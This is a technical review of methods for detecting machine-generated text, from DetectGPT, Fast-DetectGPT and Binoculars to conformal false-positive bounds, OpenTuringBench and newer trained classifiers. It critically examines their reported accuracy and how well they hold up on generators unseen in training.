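H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability at x, and its trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature in all directions. Near a peak the log-probability curves downwards, so the trace is negative and d(x) is positive. The derivation idealises texts as points in a continuous space of meanings, but it explains why the quality of the rewordings matters. Random word substitutions performed poorly because they make almost any text less probable.

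The original DetectGPT experiments used five open models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories from Reddit. On news from GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.95, while the best earlier probability measure had 0.81. On stories, DetectGPT's average advantage was only 0.01. Trained classifiers matched DetectGPT on English news but failed on German news, where DetectGPT performed almost as well as it had on English.

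DetectGPT needed a lot of computation, because the scoring model had to run separately on about 100 copies of each text. It also worked best when the scoring model was the generator itself, and OpenAI did not give outsiders ChatGPT's probabilities for a text. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) later ran DetectGPT with GPT-Neo as a substitute, and its average AUROC was 0.82 on ChatGPT's texts and 0.62 on GPT-4's. Plain log-probability with the same substitute did better without the copies, reaching 0.94 and 0.82.

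### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing alternative tokens

Changing one word in a text changes the context for every later word, which is why DetectGPT has to score each copy from scratch. Bao and colleagues left the text as it was. At each position they asked which other tokens a model might have put there, and how probable those would have been. The score is

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log-probability that the text would have on average if a sampling model had chosen the token at each position, and σ is the standard deviation of that quantity. In symbols, μ = Σₜ Σᵥ s(v) log p(v). Here v runs over the whole vocabulary, and s(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the sampling model and the scoring model give to v at position t.

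Bao and colleagues first estimated μ and σ from 10,000 random alternatives per position. They then noticed that the models' output already contains every probability in the formula, so μ and σ can be calculated exactly. Fast-DetectGPT takes one model run if the same model does the sampling and the scoring, and two otherwise. On news texts from five generators, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes, making it roughly 340 times faster.

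With a single model, −μ is the total entropy, which measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions across the text. The numerator is then the sum of log-probability and entropy, two measures that researchers had used separately for years. A predictable text counts as suspicious only if it is more predictable than the model's probabilities would suggest for that context.

Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.99 on five open models when each scored its own text, against 0.96 for DetectGPT. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which other models scored, it averaged 0.93 against 0.72. The improvement of "around 75%" that the paper reports is the share of the gap between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect score that Fast-DetectGPT closed. On stories, it caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 1%, but catching 89% of GPT-4's meant a false positive rate of nearly 10%. These tests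 had 150 machine texts per dataset and generator. If the human sets were the same size, a 1% false positive rate means that only one or two human-written stories were misclassified.

### Binoculars: dividing by what a second model expects

A detector normally sees a chatbot's answer without the request that produced it. If the request was strange, the answer looks improbable on its own, even though the chatbot took the easiest route through it. Hans and colleagues (2024) designed Binoculars for this problem, in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. It uses two similar language models, usually Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. If p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v at position t, then

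log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

B(x) = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator of the ratio measures how unlikely the actual tokens are. The denominator measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other model at the same positions, and it rises wherever the context allows many possible continuations. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Computing the ratio requires running each model once.

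Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a sentence about a lighthouse that sells insurance, and it answers "The lighthouse sold insurance", where each word is one token. If both models can see the request, the first might give each word a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.25 each, while the second might give the same candidates 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The perplexity is (0.5⁴)^(−1/4), or 2. The log cross-perplexity is −(0.5 log 0.4 + 0.5 log 0.3), or 1.06. The ratio of log-perplexity to log cross-perplexity is log 2 / 1.06, or 0.65.

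Without the request, both models are much less certain. The first gives each word of the sentence a probability of 0.08 and each of 46 alternatives 0.02, while the second spreads its probability evenly over all 47. Perplexity rises to 12.5, which has a log of 2.53. But the log cross-perplexity also rises, to log 47 = 3.85, so the ratio stays almost the same at 2.53 / 3.85 = 0.66.

For comparison, the table also includes a person who always picks one of the less likely candidates, first on an ordinary subject with three candidates per word and then on an unusual subject with 47 candidates per word.

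| Four-word passage | Perplexity | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Binoculars ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, request in view | 2 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Machine, request missing | 12.5 | 2.53 | 3.85 | 0.66 |
| Human, ordinary subject | 4 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| Human, odd subject | 50 | 3.91 | 3.85 | 1.02 |

The machine's odd sentence has a perplexity of 12.5 and the person's ordinary one has a perplexity of 4, so any threshold high enough to flag the first also flags the second. The Binoculars ratio separates them easily.

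The invented numbers make Binoculars look better than real text would, because the whole context in the example is uncertain. If the request forces one bizarre word into an otherwise predictable spot, the surprise at that spot goes up but the cross-perplexity does not. Replacing one of the four words with a word of probability 0.001, in a context with only three expected candidates, raises the ratio from 0.66 to 1.15. A single case like this would hardly matter in a text of several hundred words.

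Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without training on ChatGPT's output. The test used a version of ChatGPT from early 2024 or earlier. Binoculars is similar to Fast-DetectGPT in that both compare the log-probability of the actual tokens with an expected value for the same positions. Fast-DetectGPT uses the difference between the two values, while Binoculars uses their ratio, and the two methods' results tend to be correlated.

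### Known failures

Language models can nearly memorise famous texts, which makes those texts look extremely predictable. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars classifies the US Constitution as machine-generated. Dividing by the cross-perplexity does not help here. If both models give every correct next word a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over 100 others, the log-perplexity is 0.010, the log cross-perplexity is 0.102 and the ratio is about 0.10, far below anything in the table. In 2019, Gehrmann and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing human texts published close to or after the release of GPT-2. A user who needs to check an older text can't do that, and newer reference models have usually trained on more published human writing.

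Formulaic prose causes a milder version of the same error. Someone writing a standard thank-you letter usually picks the expected word, as a generator would. The expected values in Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars correct for predictable contexts, but not for a writer who always chooses the most likely word. Bao and colleagues also warn that these detectors may flag non-native English writers more often.

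Stock phrases also make machine text harder to detect. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) consider machine texts in which a share α of the sentences could equally have come from a person. They prove that, if the sentences are independent, the length of text the best possible detector needs to reach a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α)². A machine text that is half stock phrases must therefore be about four times as long as one with none to be detected equally well.

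Real mixtures of human and machine writing are also difficult. Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, measured AUROC only over false positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5. On texts that a person began and a model continued, Binoculars scored 0.66 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.68. On human texts that a model had polished, they scored 0.59 and 0.61, though it is debatable whether a detector should flag such texts.

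Short texts are hard for any method that averages noisy evidence. If tokens were independent, halving the noise would take four times as many of them. The opening tokens are also the least reliable, since the model has little context for them. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* that scores vary most at the start of a text and then settle. When Bao and colleagues tested longer stories, Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate, but DetectGPT did not always improve, possibly because T5 fills gaps less well when it has more than about 20 to fill at once.

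### When the reference model is unlike the generator

All these methods assume that different language models assign similar probabilities to words because they were trained on similar text. The assumption held fairly well for ChatGPT in 2023, but results from 2025 and 2026 are much less consistent.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, tested several detectors on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, used three newer benchmarks, HART, DetectRL-X and GEN. The table gives AUROC, with the detector each paper introduced in the last column.

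| Test | Plain log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| HART | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| DetectRL-X | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| GEN | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did slightly worse than guessing on GEN. AUROC makes the DetectRL-X results look better than they are. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 86% of the machine texts in HART but only 9% in DetectRL-X, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

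The average over GEN's eight generators hides large differences between them. When Falcon-7B scored texts from GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, plain log-probability had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning that the machine's text was less predictable than the human's in 97 pairs out of 100. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the AUROC was 0.78. A detector with an AUROC of 0.03 is very informative if the user reverses its verdicts, but the user has to know which generator wrote the text to know when to do so. A similar reversal may explain why plain log-probability scored very low on Claude's texts in an earlier test. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), which compared many detectors, also calls the direction of the perplexity signal on modern models counter-intuitive.

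Such signals have reversed before. Gehrmann and colleagues found low entropy in generated text, whereas a 2008 study had found the opposite, and they attributed the change to better language models. Four years after Gehrmann's paper, Mitchell and colleagues found that high entropy more often indicated machine-generated text. The accuracy of a detector built on either pattern therefore depends on how generators write at the time.

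The new detector from Tang, Li and colleagues measures how much context raises each token's score. One reference model scores the token twice, first with all the preceding text and then with only the token just before it. The gain is the difference between the two scores. The detector subtracts the average gain expected under the model at that position, adds up the results and divides by their expected spread. This applies the idea behind Fast-DetectGPT to the effect of context instead of to probability itself. The detector did best overall, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts.

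*Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) offers further evidence that plain probability has become a weak signal. Log-probability and LASTDE, a more elaborate probability-based detector, performed close to random guessing on texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with accuracy mostly below 65%.

Comparing headline figures across papers is risky. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *DetectZoo*, put 36 text detectors into one toolkit because published scores could not be compared when researchers split texts into tokens, chose thresholds and divided their data differently. DetectGPT's AUROC on news from GPT-NeoX was 0.95 in its own paper and 0.72 in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues gave the generator 120 tokens of human text to continue instead of 30, so the two figures are for rather different tasks.

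### AdaDetectGPT and its guarantee

Fast-DetectGPT treats a drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 as equal to a drop from 0.005 to 0.0005, since both are the same distance on a logarithmic scale. People and machines may differ much more in one range than in the other. AdaDetectGPT therefore passes each log-probability through a curve w, called a witness function, which it fits to a collection of human texts:

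T(x) = Σₜ [w(log p(xₜ)) − mₜ] / √(Σₜ sₜ²)

Here mₜ and sₜ² are the mean and variance of w(log p(v)) when the model itself draws the token v at position t. If w leaves its input unchanged, the formula is Fast-DetectGPT with a single model. Fitting w means solving a small system of linear equations and usually takes less than a minute. AdaDetectGPT uses a language model's probabilities but also learns from data, as trained classifiers do.

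Zhou and colleagues report improvements over Fast-DetectGPT of up to 37% when the reference model is the generator. Like Fast-DetectGPT's 75%, this percentage is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that was closed. For GPT-2's stories, the AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.935. On GPT-4o, where the detector had to use a substitute reference model, the average AUROC rose only from 0.957 to 0.959.

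The statistical guarantee is the more original part. If the reference model generated the text, each term in the sum has an average of zero given the tokens before it. By a version of the central limit theorem, T(x) for long texts then approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Five per cent of that distribution lies below −1.64, so a detector that flags every text scoring above −1.64 will miss about 5% of the machine texts.

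That guarantee covers missed machine texts, but a teacher usually worries more about wrongly accusing students. The false positive rate is guaranteed only to approach the best that any curve of this type could achieve, which may still be high. The human texts in Bao and colleagues' experiments scored close to 0 on Fast-DetectGPT, so a threshold of −1.64 with an unmodified log-probability would wrongly flag most texts like those. The guarantee also requires the generator's own probabilities, which companies with closed models seldom provide.

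### Conformal bounds on false positives

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, approached the problem from the other side, using a general statistical method called conformal prediction. It works with almost any detector and requires no theory of how machines write. The user collects n texts that people are known to have written, scores them all and sorts the scores from least to most machine-like. To keep the false positive rate at or below α, the threshold is the score at position

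⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 5,000 human texts and α = 0.5%, the threshold is the 4,976th score, so only 24 of the texts lie above it. If a new human text comes from the same population, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, and its chance of landing above the threshold is at most 0.5%.

Longer texts, including human ones, tended to score as more machine-like, so a single threshold high enough for long human texts let many short machine texts through. Zhu and colleagues therefore grouped the human texts by length and gave each group its own threshold. They tested this on a benchmark of 15 kinds of writing and 22 generators, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. At a 0.5% false positive rate, the share of machine texts caught rose from 70% to 84% for Binoculars and from 51% to 69% for Fast-DetectGPT. Each group needs at least 199 human texts, because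 with fewer the formula gives no usable threshold for α = 0.5%.

The bound does not guarantee that the detector will catch many machine texts. On GPT-OSS-20B, plain log-probability ranks nearly all the machine texts as more human than the human ones, so a conformal threshold would limit false positives but catch almost no machine texts. The bound is also an average over the population. The false positive rate can be 0.5% overall but much higher for a small group whose prose is unusually predictable.

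Its main assumption is that new human texts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold for Binoculars on one collection and applying it to others. False positive rates were higher when the first collection covered only BBC news, scientific abstracts or answers from an online forum than when it was mixed. Tang, Li and colleagues set ordinary thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on GEN, and their own detector then flagged nearly 7% of the human texts in DetectRL-X. A university could set its threshold on essays from before ChatGPT, which students almost certainly wrote themselves, but the bound would hold only if current students write on similar subjects and in a similar way.

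## OpenTuringBench and tests on generators unseen in training

TuringBench did not show how well a trained classifier works on text from generators that were not in its training data. Later researchers have tested this directly, mostly on newer datasets, because TuringBench has become too easy for detectors.

### Later scores on TuringBench

In *DeTeCtive*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five classifiers on texts from all 19 TuringBench generators together. All five scored above 99% on average recall, the mean of the shares of machine and human texts that a detector labels correctly. Guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa, which had averaged an F1 of 0.83 in the original tests, reached 0.99. The two figures come from different tests, since Uchendu and colleagues had trained one classifier per generator and tested on half-articles. Still, with all five methods above 99%, the benchmark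 is of little use for ranking them. Attribution has improved much less. The best F1 that Guo and colleagues report is 0.83, two points above RoBERTa's score in 2021.

Binoculars, which had done well on ChatGPT's texts, scored only 51% on TuringBench, probably because some of the old generators' texts were too badly written to look predictable. *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) reprints a GPT-2 PyTorch passage that drifts senselessly between painting a ceiling and painting a floor.

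Bhattacharjee and Liu (2023), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, asked two of OpenAI's chat models whether an AI or a human had written each of a set of TuringBench articles. GPT-3.5 recognised fewer than half of the machine texts from most generators, but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human articles. GPT-4 flagged about 97% or more of the texts from every generator, but also over 95% of the human articles. Yet GPT-4 classified human-written *New York Times* articles and film reviews almost perfectly. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect that the collection process left stray characters in TuringBench's human articles. If those characters are more common in the human articles than in the machine ones, a trained classifier could use them too, and part of the 99% would be an artifact.

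Wu, Zhan and colleagues judged in their survey that TuringBench's samples no longer suit current detectors. Much of the later work uses M4 and MAGE, two benchmarks published in 2024. M4 has texts from eight generators in nine languages, and MAGE has texts from 27 generators in ten domains. MAGE also has separate tests for generators and domains unseen in training. Guo and colleagues report that a classifier based on Longformer, an encoder for long texts, had an average recall of 87% on the unseen generators and 68% in the unseen domains.

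Guo and colleagues' own classifier uses contrastive training, which adjusts an encoder until texts of similar origin have similar vectors (lists of numbers). Texts by the same model should end up closest together, then texts by models from the same company, then texts by any two models. Human texts should be furthest from all of these. The classifier stores the vectors of its training texts and gives a new text the label of its nearest neighbours. A new model's output should then land closer to other machine texts than to human ones, even if the classifier has no label for that model. On MAGE, this raised average recall to 92% for unseen generators and 83% for unseen domains. When Guo and colleagues added labelled texts from the new domains to the store, recall on those domains rose from 83% to 90% without retraining, though the domains were then no longer unseen.

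### Seven open models and seven tasks

La Cava and Tagarelli built OpenTuringBench, their successor to TuringBench, with open models, which anyone can download and run. They collected 41,426 articles that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2022, in 42 subject categories. They then gave seven models each article's headline, category and date and had each model write an article. The models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-3, NeuralChat and SOLAR, have between 3.8 and 10.7 billion parameters. The temperature was set to 0.01, so the models almost always took the most probable token.

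After failed outputs were removed, the main collection held 331,408 articles, and 80% of them were used for training. Including the special test sets, OpenTuringBench contains 543,091 texts.

| Task | Test texts | Difference from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | 33,051 | None |
| E1 | 66,102 | Temperature of 0.7 or 1.0 |
| E2 | 33,051 | Llama and Qwen versions with about 70 billion parameters |
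| E3 | 33,042 | Each model rewrites its own articles |
| E4 | 65,718 | Each model revises or continues human articles |
| E5 | 6,573 | Essays instead of news |
| E6 | 8,193 | An unseen generator, Yi-1.5-9B |

Every task has a detection version and an attribution version. E2 is probably milder than it sounds, because it includes larger versions of only two of the seven models. Its test set is also exactly as large as E0's, so most of the texts may be the same in both.

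### A detector trained on triplets

The benchmark comes with a detector, OTBDetector, which also uses contrastive training but in a simpler form. It is based on Longformer, which can read 4,096 tokens where BERT stops at 512. The encoder turns each token of an article into a vector, and the average of these is the article's vector h. Training uses three articles at a time: an anchor a, a positive example p with the same label, and a negative example n with a different one. The loss to minimise is

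L = Σ max(d(hₐ, hₚ) − d(hₐ, hₙ) + λ, 0)

where d is the distance between two vectors and λ is a margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.3. The anchor and the positive example are two HuffPost articles 0.2 apart, and the negative example is a Gemma article 0.4 from the anchor. The loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1, so training pushes the Gemma article away or pulls the two human articles together. Once the Gemma article is 0.6 away, the sum is negative, so the loss is set to zero and this triplet has no effect on training.

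After training, the detector calculates the average vector for each label and gives a new article the label with the nearest average. Because the detector learns distances between texts, it may place an unseen generator's articles near those of a related model. But it always assigns one of the labels it has, so in attribution it can't mark a text as coming from some other generator.

### Detection scores that flagging everything can match

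La Cava and Tagarelli say in their main text that detection appears easy, with F1 scores consistently above 0.9. Their full results are more mixed, and an F1 of 0.9 is easy to reach on this benchmark. It has seven machine-generated articles for every human one, so a program that labels every article machine-generated has a precision of 0.875, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.93.

The table compares that program with five of the detectors. Entropy uses probabilities to measure how uncertain a small GPT-2 model is at each token. LM Detector is a compact model related to BERT that the team trained on the benchmark.

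| Detector | E0 | Temperature 1.0 | Human text, revised by a model | Human text, continued by a model | Unseen generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LM Detector | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
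| OTBDetector | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

No detector beats the program that flags everything on either kind of mixed text. Entropy scores highest among the real detectors on both kinds, but only by flagging nearly everything. On E0, its precision is 0.882 and its recall is 0.999, so it wrongly flags about 93% of the human articles.

LM Detector makes the opposite error. It flags hardly any human articles, but it catches only 13% of the articles that a model revised and 1% of those that a model continued. OTBDetector probably does about the same, although its scores seem to be calculated differently. An F1 for one class must lie between the precision and the recall, yet on continued text OTBDetector has a precision of 0.892, a recall of 0.156 and an F1 of 0.091. Its figures, and Fast-DetectGPT's, therefore look like averages over the human and machine classes, weighted by size,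 while most other rows cover the machine class alone. Recall averaged this way equals accuracy, so if OTBDetector recognised all the human articles, which make up about an eighth of the set, it caught roughly 13% of the revised articles and 3% of the continued ones.

The essay task has no human texts, so precision is perfect by construction and a detector that flags everything gets a perfect F1. Entropy scores 0.999 on this task and OTBDetector scores 0.981. OTBDetector's score shows only that it flags most machine essays, and it might flag most human essays too.

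The unseen-generator task is more informative because about half of its texts are human. Entropy's precision falls to 0.52 while its recall stays at 0.999, so it must be flagging over 90% of the human articles as machine-generated. OTBDetector and LM Detector each have precision and recall of 0.999. They succeed on a generator absent from training, but the task includes only one such generator, which has the same architecture as Llama and writes the same kind of article.

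All the human articles in these tests come from HuffPost, so the trained classifiers may have learned only to recognise HuffPost's articles. Such a classifier would label the human articles as human and flag both Yi's news and the essays as machine-generated, but it would miss HuffPost articles that a model had revised or continued. The trained classifiers' scores roughly follow this pattern. Differences in style could also produce it, and telling the two explanations apart would require tests on human essays or on human articles from another publication.

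### Attribution outside the training conditions

Attribution scores fall much further than detection scores when conditions change. OTBDetector's F1 is 0.997 on E0, where the test articles come from the same models and settings as the training articles. It falls to 0.98 when the temperature is raised to 0.7, and to 0.84 at 1.0. La Cava and Tagarelli call 0.84 the best result at that temperature, but their table lists 0.89 for DeTeCtive. When the models rewrite their own articles, OTBDetector scores 0.87.

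It scores 0.51 on essays, 0.29 on human articles that a model revised, and 0.15 on human articles that a model continued. With eight labels, random guessing would be right about one time in eight.

The near-perfect score on E0 probably depends in part on the test's uniformity. At a temperature of 0.01, each model's output has little randomness, and its articles are similar in length. Gemma's articles average 342 words and NeuralChat's 585, with a standard deviation below 100 words for every model, while the human articles average 512 words with a standard deviation of 334. An essay or a revised article has a different length for reasons unrelated to the model. La Cava and Tagarelli do not report a test with matched lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

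Yi was not seen in training, and the detectors had no "other" label for its articles. La Cava and Tagarelli expected detectors to attribute them to Llama, because the two models share an architecture. OTBDetector's recall on this task was 0.595. If Llama counted as the right answer for Yi's articles, and if OTBDetector recognised all the human articles, it attributed fewer than one in five of Yi's articles to Llama.

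### Losses between datasets

*Detecting the Machine*, published in March 2026, does match the lengths of human and machine texts. It uses two sets of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs human answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers by Mistral-7B. Each human answer is paired with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Five encoders were trained on one set and tested on both.

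When trained and tested on the same dataset, every encoder had an AUROC of at least 0.99 except DeBERTa, which got 0.95 on ELI5. The next table shows the results for encoders trained on HC3. The last column gives the average score of the human answers in ELI5, on a scale where 1 means certainly machine-generated.

| Encoder | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on ELI5 | Average score of human answers |
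|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 80% | 0.41 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 85% | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 88% | 0.13 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 84% | 0.23 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 57% | 0.85 |

RoBERTa has the highest AUROC on the new dataset but the second-lowest accuracy. It still ranks machine answers above human ones, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 its errors are nearly all false positives. Half the answers are human, and RoBERTa gives the machine answers an average score of 0.999, so its 80% accuracy means it wrongly flags about 41% of the human answers. The same calculation gives 85% for DeBERTa. A school that chose either detector because of its AUROC would wrongly accuse many people.

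The switch from HC3 to ELI5 changes both the generator and the human writers. To separate the two effects, *Detecting the Machine* also tested the HC3-trained encoders on five unseen models, all small open ones from the Llama and Qwen families. Changing the generator made little difference on HC3's questions, where RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 whichever model had written the answers. Changing the dataset could matter far more, since DeBERTa was close to guessing for all five models on ELI5's questions. Because DeBERTa gives such high scores to ELI5's human answers, its failure there is largely due to unfamiliar human writing.

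The paper calls this a shift of domain, from formal to conversational writing, but 69% of the question pairs in HC3 also come from the Reddit forum behind ELI5. Some of the loss may therefore be due to how researchers prepared the two datasets. Mistral's output, for example, was limited to 150 tokens, so many of its answers may break off mid-sentence, a clue that a classifier might not find elsewhere. Formatting can provide similar clues.

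A generator's closeness to ChatGPT in vector space doesn't appear to predict whether a ChatGPT detector will also work on that generator's text. The two Qwen models lay closest to ChatGPT in DeBERTa's vector space, yet they caused the largest losses for most of the encoders. Most of the correlations between distance and loss are weak enough to be due to chance.

### Linear probes

An encoder that is retrained in full can easily pick up accidental features of its training set. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) left a language model unchanged and trained only a simple linear classifier on its internal state.

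As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents each token as a vector, called a hidden state. The team ran texts through Llama-3-8B and kept the last token's hidden state at every layer, which has 4,096 numbers. They reduced these to the 100 combinations of numbers that varied most across the training texts and fitted a logistic regression to each layer. The regression's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, from human towards machine. The score of a new text is

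s = (1/L) Σ hₗ · vₗ

where L is the number of layers, hₗ is the text's reduced hidden state at layer l, and vₗ is the direction for that layer, scaled to length 1. Llama only reads the text here, so the generator can be a closed model.

There are two reasons to expect such a probe to transfer. First, it can draw only a flat boundary between human and machine texts, so it has little capacity to memorise the quirks of a dataset. When Quaremba and colleagues used networks that can draw curved boundaries instead, performance fell on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Second, they found that the hidden states of machine texts vary along fewer directions than those of human texts in all the datasets they examined. If this is common to language models, a direction learned from one generator should work for others. The learned directions were very similar across subsets of the same benchmark, but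 only moderately similar across benchmarks.

The abstract reports a gain of 11 points in AUROC (on a scale of 100) on unfamiliar data and a need for fewer than 100 training examples, but these results come from separate tests. The gain comes from probes trained on 1,500 texts. Across the 16 settings, the better probe beat the strongest rival in each by 0.4 to 11.9 points, and by 5.7 on average, so 11 points is near the top of the range. The claim about training examples comes from tests on familiar data, where probes nearly reached their best score with 10 to 100 examples and RoBERTa needed many more.

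The largest gains came from changes of task, such as training on summaries of Wikipedia articles and testing on human paragraphs that a model had extended. To test a change of generator, the team trained on texts from one model and tested on texts from another. They used texts by Cohere's model, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral from RAID, a large benchmark that also contains deliberately altered texts. The better probe had an average AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, 1.5 to 3.2 points above the best rival. RoBERTa already scored between 0.91 and 0.97 in the same tests, which left little room for improvement.

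Probes may help with the mixed texts that OpenTuringBench's classifiers handled poorly. On the extended Wikipedia paragraphs, the better probe had an AUROC of 0.94 after training on the same task and 0.81 after training on other tasks, while the best competing methods had 0.75 and 0.74. The score it gave a human text also rose with the amount of AI editing, although it had trained only on texts labelled human or machine. But Quaremba and colleagues report only AUROC, and a detector can have a high AUROC on a new dataset and still have an unusable threshold, as RoBERTa's 41% rate of wrongly flagged answers shows.

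### Separating the verdict from the generator

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) handled accidental features differently in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*. Their classifier also learns to identify the generator, so that it can remove that information when classifying a text as human or machine-written.

A BERT encoder feeds two branches. One predicts whether a text is human or machine, and the other predicts which generator wrote it. Each branch has to compress its input under a rule called the information bottleneck, which minimises

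−I(z; y) + β I(x; z)

Here x is the text, y the correct label and z the branch's internal representation. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the branch for keeping what predicts the label, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

Training then disturbs each branch by mixing in statistics from the other, so that neither depends on the other's features. The last stage trains each branch to do well at its own task and badly at the other's. This adjusts the human-or-machine branch to remove any remaining clues to the particular generator. The features that remain should be common to machine text in general and so apply to an unseen generator.

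Pu and colleagues grouped 20 of MAGE's generators into seven families and held out one family at a time. Humans wrote half of the texts in each test, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Unseen family | Ordinary BERT | Two-branch classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 60.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| LLaMA | 83.1% | 88.0% |
| OPT | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| GLM | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| BigScience | 96.4% | 96.7% |
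| EleutherAI | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The gain of up to 24.2 points cited in the abstract is the classifier's gain over Fast-DetectGPT on GLM. Its average gain over ordinary BERT is just under 4 points. Scores vary far more with the choice of unseen family, differing by 28 points between FLAN-T5 and EleutherAI for the same method.

More varied training data helped both classifiers. Pu and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 texts, drew it from two, three, four or five model families, and tested on OPT. Going from two families to five raised the two-branch classifier's accuracy from 73% to 83% and ordinary BERT's from 73% to 78%. They conclude that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume, but the experiment can't establish this because they never varied the volume.

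### Adding generators one at a time

Another way to handle a new generator is to collect some of its texts and update the classifier. OTBDetector has to be retrained for this, which takes more work as the number of generators grows. Training only on the new texts is quicker but tends to make a network lose what it learned about the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, avoid it in attribution by never changing the encoder after its initial training. Their method, RidgeFT, converts each text into a vector in three fixed steps. First, the frozen encoder produces an initial vector. A correction then shrinks the directions in which texts by the same generator differ most, since these probably reflect topic or length. Finally, a fixed random transformation creates a larger set of features, z, which can represent distinctions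 that were not needed to tell the first generators apart.

For each generator c, RidgeFT stores the number of texts, the sum of their vectors and the sum of the products z zᵀ. It can then discard the texts. The classifier's weights are

W = (A + λI)⁻¹ B

where A is a weighted total of the stored products, B has one column for each generator's weighted vector sum, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. When a new generator appears, its sums go into A and B and the computer solves the equation again. The old generators' sums do not change, so nothing erases them.

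In the main test the classifier started with five sources and then added a sixth. Its F1 was 0.90 on the old sources but 0.80 on the new one. Its overall F1 was 0.89, which was 0.04 higher than that of the best competing method. RidgeFT needs labelled texts from the new source, so the generator is no longer unseen when the classifier learns to identify it. Anyone can obtain such texts from a publicly available model on the day of its release, but not from a model that its owner keeps private or has modified.

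### The age of the generators

None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. The generators in the newer experiments are mostly small open models or older chatbots.

| Detector or experiment | Generators |
|---|---|
| OTBDetector | Seven open models with up to 10.7 billion parameters, larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, Yi-1.5-9B |
| Encoders trained on HC3 or ELI5 | ChatGPT, Mistral-7B and five Llama and Qwen models with up to 13 billion parameters |
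| Linear probes, change of generator | Cohere's model, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral |
| Two-branch classifier | Seven families, of which GPT-3.5 Turbo is the newest member |
| RidgeFT | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Moonshot, Mixtral and three generations of Llama |

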